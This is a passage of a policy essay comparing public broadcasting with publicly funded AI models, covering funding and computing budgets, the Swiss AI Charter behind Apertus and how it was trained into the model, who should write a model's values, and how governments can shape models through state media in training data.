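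Moss also said that the government may choose among applicants on legitimate grounds, and that it may pay for its own speech and control its content. The legal form of an AI model's builder therefore matters. If a federal department built a model itself, its lawyers could argue that the model's answers were the government's own speech. An outside body such as the Allen Institute, which builds OLMo, would have a better case that the government was punishing someone else's speech. No court has yet decided how this distinction applies to a language model.

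Officials can also withhold money without a vote in Congress. The Education Department ended a five-year grant for children's programmes the day after Trump's order. The federal disaster agency had frozen money for emergency warning equipment in February 2025, and released it in April after the corporation sued. OLMo also receives money from an executive agency, the National Science Foundation, and Ottawa could similarly stop paying Cohere because it plans to pay in stages.

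### Switzerland holds a vote and the BBC runs short

On 8 March 2026, more than 60 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a popular initiative to cut the household broadcasting fee from 335 to 200 francs a year and exempt businesses. The initiative would have cost the national broadcaster, SRG, about half of its fee income.

SRG still lost funding, because the government had already decided to lower the fee to 300 francs by 2029 to weaken support for the initiative. SRG was planning to cut about 900 full-time jobs. A referendum protects a broadcaster well against a parliament that dislikes its news coverage, since opponents must also persuade the public. But even a failed campaign can pressure ministers into granting part of what its supporters want.

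The BBC is slowly losing licence fee payers. The fee brought in about £3.8 billion in 2024–25, but each year more households evade it or say they no longer need a licence. Inflation has also reduced the fee's real value, particularly after the government froze it for two years from 2022. In April 2026 the BBC told staff that it would cut up to 2,000 jobs to save £500 million over two years.

The government is now considering making subscribers to Netflix, Prime Video and Disney+ pay the licence fee even if they never use the BBC, according to C21Media's *UK streaming customers reportedly face paying BBC licence fee under government plan* (2026). The market research firm Ampere Analysis estimates that this could raise another £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). But Hibbs reports that the speculation has already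 prompted a petition with 600,000 signatures.

*Open letter on BBC funding* (2026), sent to the Prime Minister on 4 December, asks for a universal contribution instead and claims it could cost less than today's fee. The arithmetic supports this, because if 80 per cent of households pay £180, charging every household £144 would raise the same sum, before any discounts for poorer people.

The BBC's income fell without any minister having to threaten it. A government can weaken a broadcaster by leaving an outdated charge unchanged, and can truthfully say that it hasn't cut anything. A public AI body would be weakened in the same way if its grant stayed the same while its costs rose.

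### Computing time is money too

Unlike broadcasters, AI builders need months of uninterrupted time on thousands of processors. A government can supply this through a public computing centre without giving them cash, as Switzerland did for Apertus.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe how much the training run depended on the centre's goodwill. A single job could last at most 48 hours, so each job queued the next one. The centre reserved a group of processors for the largest jobs, kept spare machines ready in case others failed, and postponed updates that would have interrupted training.

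An operator under political pressure could quietly withdraw any of this help. It could delay a model until after an election by lowering the project's priority in the computer queue or scheduling maintenance for an inconvenient month. No legislator would have to vote on either decision, whereas more than 400 members of the House of Representatives went on record when they voted on public broadcasting's money. The risk looks small in Switzerland, since ETH Zurich runs the centre and helps build the model. It would be greater where a ministry owned the machine.

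A team that lost access to its machine would keep nearly all its work. The Apertus software saved the model's state every 250 training steps, so an interruption set training back by a few hours at most. Moving to another machine would be harder. Engineers at the Swiss centre had to work around a graphics driver fault, patch the operating system and rebuild parts of the software before the training ran steadily, and they would have to repeat some of that work elsewhere.

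So a public AI body should have a contract for computing time that specifies the number of hours, the dates and the priority of its jobs. If the computing centre failed to deliver, the state would owe the body enough cash to rent the same capacity elsewhere. This is an inference from the broadcasting disputes, and it would work only if the body owned the saved copies of the model.

### What five years might cost

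Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main Apertus run used about 6 million processor-hours, a figure that leaves out failures, downtime and early problems. They think a team with a working system could realistically train the model again in about 90 days on 4,096 processors. That comes to

4,096 × 24 × 90 ≈ 8.8 million processor-hours.

The team does not give a price for the run. At an assumed 3 francs per chip per hour, which is within the range cloud companies have charged for comparable chips in recent years, it would cost about 26.5 million francs. Electricity would account for about a million francs of this, based on the team's figure of 5 gigawatt-hours and a price of 20 centimes per kilowatt-hour.

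The other figures in the next table are assumptions for an imaginary Swiss body that trains one model of this size, improves it for five years and also runs a public chatbot.

| Item | Assumption | Five-year cost (million francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.8 million hours at 3 francs | 26.5 |
| Trial runs and smaller models | 3 million hours | 9.0 |
| Staff | 60 people at 180,000 francs a year | 54.0 |
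| Post-training | 2 million hours, plus 1 million francs a year for sample answers and ratings | 11.0 |
| Evaluation | 2 million francs a year for outside testers and their computing | 10.0 |
| Hosting | 200 processors running all the time | 26.3 |
| **Total** | | **136.8** |

This is about 27 million francs a year, or around 7 francs per Swiss household, compared with the current broadcasting fee of 335 francs. The main training run accounts for only a fifth of the total, so a government that funds only that run leaves out most of the cost of a public service.

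Computing makes up about half of the budget, so whoever allocates the processors controls about as much of it as whoever provides the cash. Each franc added to the assumed hourly rate for computing raises the total by about 22.6 million francs.

### How a commission would check the request

A KEF for AI would start from the task parliament had set, such as maintaining an open model in the four national languages and offering it to the public. The builder would then submit the table above with supporting evidence. The commission would need auditors and a lawyer, as KEF has, and also people who have run large training jobs and have no financial interest in the companies selling the chips.

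The commission might begin with the main run. The builder has asked for 8.8 million hours, although the Apertus team counted about 6 million in its own run. Some allowance for breakdowns is reasonable, but the engineers have already solved many of the problems that slowed the first attempt. If the commission accepted 7.5 million hours, it would save about 4 million francs.

Hosting is harder to judge because nobody knows how many people will use the chatbot. The commission could approve 100 processors for the first two years and 200 after that, which would save 5.3 million francs. It could promise more processors if queues grew. It would also subtract any customer income and donated computing time. With neither, it would recommend 127.5 million francs.

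The commission should refuse to consider whether the model is too critical of the government, or whether the builder should change its written principles before getting any money. If it considered either question, it would be doing what the Constitutional Court barred Saxony-Anhalt from doing. Parliament could still reject the total as unaffordable, or remove the chatbot from the builder's task and pay less.

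The commission would know less than KEF, which can compare a broadcaster's costs with decades of accounts and with other broadcasters' costs. Few public teams have published the details of even one large training run. The commission could partly make up for this by requiring every builder it funds to publish its processor-hours, as the Apertus team did.

### Rising costs

A longer settlement gives a government fewer chances to interfere, but AI costs can change a lot in five years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. If that rate continued, a public body trying to keep pace would have to increase its spending on a training run from 26.5 million francs now to about 2.1 billion five years later, which no commission would approve.

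It probably wouldn't need to. Better methods and chips make it cheaper to reach any given level of ability, so a fixed budget buys a better model each time, even as that model falls further behind those of the largest companies. Whether this is good enough depends on the task. A model for translating official documents can be useful even if it is years behind the best, but a chatbot meant to draw people away from commercial ones wouldn't be useful if it were that far behind.

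It would therefore make sense to split the settlement. Staff, evaluation and buying sample answers come to 69 million francs in the example, and the government could fix that part for five years, with a rise for inflation. It could promise the computing in hours, so that a jump in chip prices wouldn't reduce the amount of training. After two years, the commission could adjust the number of hours without a minister's involvement. If a new training run no longer looked worthwhile, the commission could recommend adapting somebody else's open model instead.

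An endowment is more realistic for public AI than for broadcasting. At a 4 per cent payout, an income of 27 million francs a year requires an endowment of about 680 million francs. Canada's 1.6 billion dollars for Cohere, invested on the same terms, would give a public AI body 64 million Canadian dollars a year indefinitely. But an endowment would not grow as fast as the cost of large training runs, so a body that wanted to stay near the frontier would soon be asking ministers for more money. An endowment that covered only the core staff and the safety tests would avoid much of that problem, and would let the body keep its independence if it lost the rest of its funding.

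### Protecting the money for safety tests

When a project runs late and short of money, it is tempting to cut testing. Users notice if a model is slow or unavailable, but not if nobody has checked whether it gives useful help to someone making a weapon. In the example, evaluation costs 10 million francs, about 7 per cent of the total, and a single overrun in the main training run could use up much of that.

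Broadcasting has precedents for setting money aside. American law divided the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's money by a fixed formula, so its managers could not move the stations' grants to a project they preferred. In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wants any new duty for the BBC to come with enough money, or with a clear admission that the BBC will do less of something else. A parliament that orders an AI body to carry out safety tests should accept the same choice.

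Reserving a fixed percentage of the budget would be a poor way to protect testing. If the government halved the budget, the money for tests would halve too, while the model might be just as dangerous. The commission should instead estimate what the tests for each release will cost and forbid the builder to spend that money on anything else.

Requiring a model to pass tests before release could create a new weakness, because a minister who disliked the model could delay it by withholding the money for testing. The government should therefore pay the whole test budget into a separate account before the training run begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will output.

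## What values should a public model commit to, and who should write them?

A well-funded team that no minister can dismiss still has to decide how its model should answer questions about abortion, immigration or the government that pays for it. Public broadcasters have long turned values into rules that staff can follow. They start from a few broad purposes in their founding charters, write detailed editorial standards, and rule on particular programmes when people complain.

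### From public purposes to a single interview

The BBC's royal charter sets five public purposes. The BBC must provide impartial news and information, support learning, make creative and distinctive programmes, serve all the UK's nations, regions and communities, and reflect the country's culture and values to the world. Hardly anyone objects to these purposes, but they are too general to help a producer decide whom to invite onto a programme.

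Editorial standards are more helpful. The best known is due impartiality, which applies to news and political coverage on private channels as well as on the BBC. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and type of programme, so a broadcaster doesn't have to give every view equal time. Under the BBC's guidelines, its journalists also need not be neutral about basic democratic principles such as the right to vote and the rule of law.

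People still disagree about what these standards require, and rulings on individual programmes settle some of the disagreements. In August 2017 the former chancellor Nigel Lawson told Radio 4's *Today* programme that the average global temperature had slightly declined over the previous decade. This was false, and the interviewer did not challenge it. The BBC upheld complaints, and in 2018 the regulator, Ofcom, found that the programme had broken its rule on accuracy. Later that year the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include a climate change denier for balance.

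A panel could also rule on a type of answer that users of a public model had complained about, and the developers could turn the ruling into examples for the next round of post-training. This is an inference from broadcasting.

### Growth as a public purpose

Governments sometimes use a public body's charter to add aims of their own. The BBC's 2007 charter gave it a purpose connected with new technology, including a leading role in the switch to digital television. Ministers wanted the switch partly because it freed frequencies they could sell to mobile phone companies. The switch finished in 2012, and the 2017 charter dropped the purpose.

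In the current charter review, the government has suggested making economic growth a new public purpose of the BBC. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opposed the idea in its September report. The present charter mentions the creative economy, but only as something the BBC supports while serving the nations and regions. A separate purpose would rank jobs and investment alongside impartial news. Ministers could then say the BBC had failed if it made an excellent programme that created few jobs and sold badly abroad.

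The committee's position seems right, and it matters even more for AI because governments mostly discuss AI as industrial policy. Canada's published conditions for Cohere are largely about jobs, computing capacity and keeping the company in the country. If a public AI body's statute listed growth as a purpose, the builders would have a legal reason to spend next year on a tool for exporters instead of on Romansh. A government that wants both can pay for the exporters' tool through a separate contract with its own targets.

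### What the Swiss AI Charter contains

The Swiss AI Charter, the written principles behind Apertus, is closer to a broadcaster's editorial standards than to its public purposes. Version 1.0, from August 2025, is a little over two pages long and has 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues drew on Swiss constitutional values, which they list as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity, and on the country's traditions of direct democracy and privacy. Some of the borrowing is easy to recognise, although the charter doesn't cite the federal constitution article by article. The constitution requires the state to act proportionately, and clause 5.5 favours the least invasive option that still achieves what is essential. Clause 7.5 applies subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made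 at the most local level able to make them. Other parts are not especially Swiss, such as the formula in clause 1.1 that responses should be helpful, harmless and honest, which comes from American AI research.

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through the online platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88 per cent passed a basic attention check. Respondents read the full text of each article and rated how far a chatbot should follow it on a five-point scale from "always" to "always not". The last column of the table excludes respondents who were neutral or unsure.

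| Article | Example of what it requires | "Always" (%) | Agreement without neutral answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response Quality | Put factual correctness above style | 75.2 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and Reasoning Standards | Separate facts from opinion; admit when the answer is unknown | 87.1 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful Communication | Avoid privileging one culture over another | 70.3 | 95.4 |
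| 4. Preventing Harm | Refuse requests involving violence or illegal activity | 91.3 | 98.9 |
| 5. Resolving Value Conflicts | Explain which values it balanced and why | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| 6. Professional Competence Boundaries | Give background, not licensed medical or legal advice | 61.8 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective Decision-Making | Present information neutrally; prefer consensus | 61.0 | 94.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and Personal Boundaries | Support independent judgement; avoid paternalism | 72.6 | 96.4 |
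| 9. Long-term Orientation and Sustainability | Consider effects on several generations | 59.5 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human Agency | Leave final decisions to humans | 70.2 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI Identity and Limits | State that it is an AI; claim no emotions | 66.1 | 95.8 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 per cent and conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The 11 published figures average 96.4 per cent, but this makes little difference. Counting the neutral answers lowers agreement to about 91 per cent, which is still very high.

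The survey shows that the charter contains nothing most people find outrageous. It can't show much more, because each article combines several ideas and respondents could give only one answer per article. Article 7, for example, pairs neutral information, which almost everyone wants, with a preference for gradual change, which is a political opinion.

When the team also asked respondents to rank the articles by importance, Article 2, on facts and reasoning, came clearly first. Article 7, probably the most distinctively Swiss, came near the bottom, as did Article 5, which covers what the model should do when the other articles conflict.

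### How the charter reached the model

A charter affects a model only through training. The Apertus team included 226 questions and answers about the charter among the roughly 4.2 million examples in its supervised fine-tuning data. Most of the charter's influence therefore had to come from preference alignment, where training favours answers that score well.

First the team had to decide which questions the charter would govern. It used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort users' questions into controversial and uncontroversial ones. As a check, volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL labelled 800 questions by hand. The chosen set-up matched their labels 73 per cent of the time, while the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of the questions. Adding questions from two other collections brought the totals to 72,698 controversial questions and 380,537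 others. A ready-made rating model scored the answers to the uncontroversial questions without using the charter.

For the controversial questions, five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers, sometimes while playing an invented character or one modelled on the charter. The early version of Apertus wrote ten more answers to each question. The team then gave Qwen3-32B the whole charter, a question and one answer, and told it to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining.

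A language model produces probabilities, so the team could get a finer score than a whole number. It calculated

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

where p(k) is the probability that Qwen gave to the rating k. If Qwen gave 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score would be 7.1. Comparing answers in pairs worked slightly better but took more computing, so the team used pairs only to rank the five highest-scoring answers.

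The training method then compared each answer with the ten from the early Apertus. An answer that scored at least as high as nine of them got a reward of 0.9. Training made answers near the top of this ranking more likely and the rest less likely.

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Swiss reader might wonder how Qwen interpreted a clause on democratic debate. That doesn't prove that the scores were skewed, since Qwen was given the charter each time. But "neutral" and "harmful" have no fixed meaning, so the training depended on how Qwen interpreted them.

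The developers also used Qwen for too many tasks, having it choose the controversial questions, write some of the answers and score them. To test Qwen as a judge, they had it make good answers progressively worse and checked whether the scores fell. This test shows that Qwen can tell a good answer from a spoiled one, but not that its scores would match Swiss readers' preferences when two decent answers favour different values. The scoring also conflicts with clause 5.8, which gives open reasoning and the outcome equal weight, because the developers got a number without a reason.

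By May 2026 the team had moved from a single judge to several. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag describes strong open-weight models judging answers against the charter, with no direct human feedback. Several judges are better than one, although models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots.

### Apertus 1.5

According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), version 1.5 strengthens adherence to the charter, now called the Apertus Charter. The evidence for this is stronger for the smaller model. The October 2026 technical report by EPFL and its partners describes a separate final stage of training for the charter, which the 8-billion-weight model went through but the 70-billion-weight model did not. This stage uses self-distillation, which generally means training a model to give the same answers without extra guidance that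 it gives with it.

The larger model may have learned some of the charter earlier, in the preference training that both models received. But the Swiss AI Initiative says the charter's principles govern the responses of "the models", without distinguishing between them, and Public AI's main chat link leads to the larger one. A broadcaster that applied its editorial guidelines more thoroughly on its smaller channel would have to explain why. A public AI body should state on each model's download page which parts of the charter training that model received.

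### Why agreement on principles settles little

People can agree with every article of a charter and still disagree about what to do when two articles conflict. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 American adults to choose between conflicting values. Each of the ten scenarios offered two AI responses, each favouring a different one of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity.

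In one scenario, a user with few savings has had a bad day at work and wants help writing a resignation letter, effective immediately. The AI can write the letter, or it can first discuss savings, health insurance and the job market with the user. The Swiss charter supports both responses, since clause 8.1 discourages paternalism and clause 5.4 sets a presumption against irreversible steps. More than nine in ten Swiss respondents who gave an opinion endorsed both articles, so the survey doesn't show which response they would prefer.

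No value won a majority among the Americans. Safety came first for 32.6 per cent, honesty for 22.6, autonomy for 19.2, helpfulness for 18.1 and equity for 7.6. When participants saw the same scenario again with the options reversed, they changed about a fifth of their choices. They took longer over the scenarios where they changed their choice, which suggests they were torn and not just careless.

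Mitic and colleagues put the same scenarios to AI models from six developers. None of the 23 models that answered consistently enough put autonomy or helpfulness first. The largest human majority, 74 per cent, favoured autonomy in a scenario about satire, but most models chose the other response. The study used only one scenario for each pair of values, so different scenarios might have changed some results. Swiss people might also choose differently. But the study gives good reason to doubt that 97 per cent agreement on principles would persist across ten difficult questions.

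### A hard case: how should I vote?

Suppose a user asked Apertus how to vote in March 2026 on cutting the Swiss broadcasting fee from 335 to 200 francs. The user pasted in the official voting booklet and mentioned having a low income and rarely watching public television.

Article 1 supports a direct answer. Clause 1.4 requires guidance that helps users answer their questions, and clause 1.5 requires clear, actionable steps when they ask for guidance. Based on what the user has told it, the model could recommend voting yes. But Article 7 is a reason to withhold that recommendation. Under clause 7.3, information should help people deliberate without replacing democratic processes, and clause 7.4 requires the model to keep facts separate from advocacy.

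Article 8 doesn't settle the question, because respect for autonomy could mean either giving adults the recommendation they asked for or leaving them to make up their own minds.

Clause 7.6 causes a different problem because it requires the model to encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". The initiative would have taken about half of the national broadcaster's fee income, so this clause favours a no vote. Swiss popular initiatives propose changes to the constitution, usually against the government's advice, so a model that followed clause 7.6 would repeatedly lean towards the government's side, even if no minister had asked for this.

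Like public broadcasters, and unlike newspapers, a publicly funded model should not recommend how to vote, partly because one model may give the same advice to a great many people. But it can do more than list arguments for and against. A sensible ruling would let the model say which option fits the priorities the user has stated, as long as it also gives the best reason to vote the other way. In the fee vote, for example, it would have to mention that the fee was due to fall to 300 francs anyway. It should not guess the user's priorities from their income, age or language.

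Others might reasonably choose a stricter rule. Somebody would have to write down whichever rule they chose, because the charter's 11 articles support at least three different answers.

### Four possible authors

The **developers** usually write the principles. They know which instructions a model can learn, and they can test a new wording within days. But they are a small and unusual group. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared models with AI practitioners and with a representative sample of Americans. OpenAI's o1-preview came closest to the practitioners and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to the public, though neither match was perfect. Those models are old, and the results varied a good deal between values, so this is only modest evidence that developers build their own outlook into their models.

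Schlag criticises an industry in which a few people decide behind closed doors how models behave. Anyone can read the Apertus charter, but a few people still wrote it. Schlag calls it "our current view". The charter's preamble promises that the public will help refine it, and the team plans to invite other institutions and communities to take part.

A **parliament** has the best claim to speak for the whole country, but it is a poor choice to write a model's principles because its members have a direct interest in how the model describes them. The majority could also rewrite the principles after each election. And a parliament that spent a year debating a single clause might finish after the developers had released the next model.

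A council of social groups, like the one that supervises ZDF, can spot problems in the wording that developers would miss. For example, a disability organisation would notice if a clause on preventing harm led the model to refuse ordinary questions about medication. Because the council is permanent, it can also revise rules that work badly. But it represents people who belong to organisations rather than the public as a whole, and its members may settle their differences with phrases vague enough for everyone to accept.

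A **citizens' assembly** brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a more liberal law than many politicians had expected. Voters approved the change in 2018. An assembly suits difficult choices between values because its members don't face re-election. But whoever chooses the questions and the experts has a lot of influence, and the assembly disbands when it finishes, so it can't rule on later complaints. EPFL's AI Center already lists a citizens' assembly on AI among its projects, so the Apertus team would have nearby experience to draw on.

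Users are a possible fifth source. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Apertus team now gets direct feedback from real-world use for the first time, through Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss company Proton. This feedback will help the team find mistakes, but people who choose a privacy company's assistant are not a cross-section of the public, and they may rate a pleasing answer above an accurate one.

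### Experiments in public drafting

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested public drafting in 2023 with an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. They used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. The researchers kept the statements that had support across the groups and edited them into a set of principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own principles.

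The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model was about as good at language and mathematics and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this result as a sign that alignment can become more democratic. The result at least removes the objection that principles written by amateurs would make a worse model.

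The experiment was less useful for hard cases. Selecting statements with support across the groups stops a majority from imposing its views on a minority, but it also leaves out the questions on which the groups disagree. Participants voted on each statement separately and didn't have to decide which should take priority when two conflicted. The company also ran the process and could choose whether to use the result.

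In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) collect people's reasons as well as their votes. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, is meant to infer principles from records of which of two answers people preferred. Bell and colleagues show how easily this goes wrong. In one record, a user has typed a sentence containing nonsense words, and both answers politely ask what it means. The reviewer disliked one answer because it asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive. That objection would matter in a country with four official languages, but the method might instead produce a principle favouring detail, because the preferred answer is longer.

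Their method gathers such reasons, along with general statements of what people want from AI. A language model rewrites them as short principles, and software groups similar ones together. The grouping method for the general statements is designed to keep smaller groups' values represented. People in the study preferred the resulting principles to those from the earlier method, though models trained on the two sets did about equally well on standard tests.

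Bell and colleagues also found that people who rate actual answers mostly comment on helpfulness and directness, while people who describe their values in general mention safety, fairness and privacy more often. Models already refuse most dangerous requests, so raters seldom see unsafe answers. Feedback from Lumo will probably underrepresent safety, fairness and privacy in the same way.

This method can handle far more contributors than an assembly, but they don't hear each other's arguments or change their minds. It would work best before an assembly, to find out which conflicts people care about. Organisers could then show assembly members pairs of real answers to the same question, like those in the records that Bell and colleagues used, and ask them to choose one and explain why.

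### Impartiality, national values and minority rights

The constitution that inspired the Swiss charter contains conflicting provisions. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets, which is now in the constitution along with freedom of religion. If a user asks whether the ban discriminates against Muslims, "Swiss constitutional values" can support either answer.

The BBC faced a similar difficulty in 2019. Donald Trump had told four American congresswomen to "go back" to the places they came from. Naga Munchetty, a BBC presenter, said on air that being told to go back was, in her experience, "embedded in racism". The BBC's complaints unit partly upheld a complaint that she had gone on to criticise Trump's motives. After protests from staff and the public, the director-general, Tony Hall, reversed the decision. The BBC had always said it was not neutral about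 racism, but its staff could not agree on whether that let a presenter call a particular politician's words racist.

One way to reduce these conflicts is to separate how the model treats people from how it describes a dispute. Equal treatment should not depend on public opinion. The model should give a Muslim user the same quality of help as anyone else and refuse to write abuse about Muslims, even if most voters supported the ban. When it describes the ban, due impartiality applies, so it can report the vote, the supporters' arguments and the human rights objections without taking a side. Clause 3.8 of the charter similarly distinguishes defending fundamental rights from taking contested partisan positions. Some cases will fall on the boundary, as Munchetty's did, and those will need rulings.

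High average agreement can also hide what minorities think. About 60,000 of Switzerland's roughly nine million people speak Romansh, so a representative sample of 163 would include about one Romansh speaker. A survey meant to protect minorities would need to recruit extra people from small groups and report their answers separately. Good principles also don't guarantee good behaviour. Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems, as Ibrahim reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (2025).

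Another approach comes from the Netherlands, which long divided airtime among associations with Catholic, Protestant, socialist and other members, so each group could speak for itself. A public body could similarly pay several groups to post-train their own versions of one base model. Mitic and colleagues calculate that two models, one devoted to honesty and the other to autonomy, would suit their participants better than all 23 existing ones. That result depends on a simple formula for how well a model suits a person, and on everyone finding the right model. It also leaves open what the standard version, which most schools and offices would use, should do.

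### Which author for which rules

No single author suits every level, so a public body could divide the writing among several. This division is an inference from broadcasting and does not appear in any of the works cited here. The last column applies it to the question about how to vote.

| Level | Author | What it would contain for the voting question |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Parliament | A duty to inform citizens impartially and to treat every user equally |
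| Model charter | Council, after advice from a citizens' assembly | The model may match options to a user's stated priorities but may not campaign |
| Rulings on cases | Small panel appointed by the council | This answer failed because it left out the planned cut to 300 francs |
| Training data and instructions to judges | Developers | Sample answers in all four national languages that follow the ruling |

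Parliament's part should be short enough that members of different parties can agree on it and leave it unchanged for years. Preferences between policies don't belong in the statute or the model charter, so clause 7.6 would have to be removed, even if it is characteristically Swiss. If parliament wanted the model to favour gradual change, it would be asking the builders to side with it against anyone who wanted faster change.

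The council should have the final vote on the model charter, because it will still be there when a clause causes trouble. It should have to respond publicly to the assembly's recommendations and explain any rejections. The developers could propose wording and warn when a model could not be trained to follow an instruction, but they could not amend the charter themselves. They would also have to publish the prompts they gave to any model that judged answers, as the Apertus team has done.

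The developers could also use the panel's rulings to test those judges better. If the panel had ruled on 500 difficult answers, the developers could have a judge model score the same answers without seeing the rulings, then count how often it agreed with the panel. They could repeat the test in Romansh and Italian. A judge that often disagreed with the panel should not score the training data, whichever country the judge came from.

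## How could a state bend a public model, and how would outsiders find out?

A minister could get friendlier answers from a public model without changing its charter, for example by having the builders drop one newspaper from the training data or reword the chatbot's hidden instructions. The table lists the main routes of influence and the closest broadcasting parallel to each. The comparisons are inferences, and the last column assumes a fully open model.

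| Route | Closest equivalent in broadcasting | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Deciding which agencies and archives reporters may use | Additions show in the published data; omissions show only against another copy of the web |
| Post-training principles | Editorial guidelines | Visible if the builder publishes the charter, sample answers and judges' prompts |
| Evaluation criteria | A regulator's checks on political balance | Visible if the tester publishes questions and scores |
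| System prompt | A morning memo telling presenters what to stress | None in the weights |
| Staffing | Replacing the editor-in-chief | None in the files; perhaps a news report |
| Government purchasing | Giving state advertising only to friendly outlets | The contract, if anyone publishes it |

### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model without contacting its builders, because builders collect text from the web and governments publish a great deal there for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of this influence, five of them about China.

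Researchers took about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and searched for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the matching documents.

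To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

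This experiment probably exaggerates what happens in normal training, where a few thousand articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that recently added documents influence a model more. But a government could exploit this by having a small batch of text added near the end of pretraining. A public builder's data record should therefore give the documents' sources and the order in which the model was trained on them.

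Waight and colleagues could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but it appeared again when the researchers tested the much newer GPT-5.5. They have no evidence that any government influenced the models on purpose.

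Outlets under government editorial control also account for a growing share of the state and public media in English web text used to train models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million articles by state and public media from FineWeb, a widely used collection of training text. Among the English articles, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. These figures use 2025 ratings of control for every year, but 2022 ratings give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent. The latest jump came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers, while most controlled outlets stayed open to them.

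State and public media together supply only 0.19 per cent of recent English pages, so this may matter little for English. They supply 17.8 per cent of all Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian ones, mostly from controlled outlets. Their share of Scottish Gaelic pages is similar, at 6.4 per cent, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters. Governments often justify public models by the needs of small languages, where one state's output can make up a large part of the data.

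Honouring publishers' opt-outs, as Apertus does, is fair to them, but it probably removes more independent journalism than propaganda from the training data. The builder of a public model could restore some balance by paying independent broadcasters for their archives, much as GPT-NL shares revenue with publishers.

### Who chooses the filter?

Builders also make a political choice when they remove propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of an open model for European languages filtered Russian-language text. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting opinions on certain topics, so most Russian web pages on those topics reflect the state's view. They also cite decisions by Latvia's media regulator to block sites linked to Russian state media.

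So a government body's judgement was part of the case for the filter. But the makers published their reasons, so a Russian speaker in Riga who thinks the filter removes too much can dispute them, which nobody would know to do if the filter were secret.

In China, the state decides what builders must remove. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public, but not research that stays in the laboratory. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and explain their training data to regulators during inspections. If a service could shape public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register the service's algorithm.

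*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Providers must sample every data source and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". People who label training data must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

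The tests also make it hard for a provider to avoid politics altogether. The standard describes a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and another of at least 500 that it should not refuse. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A model that refused every political question would fail, so providers have to train their models to give acceptable answers.

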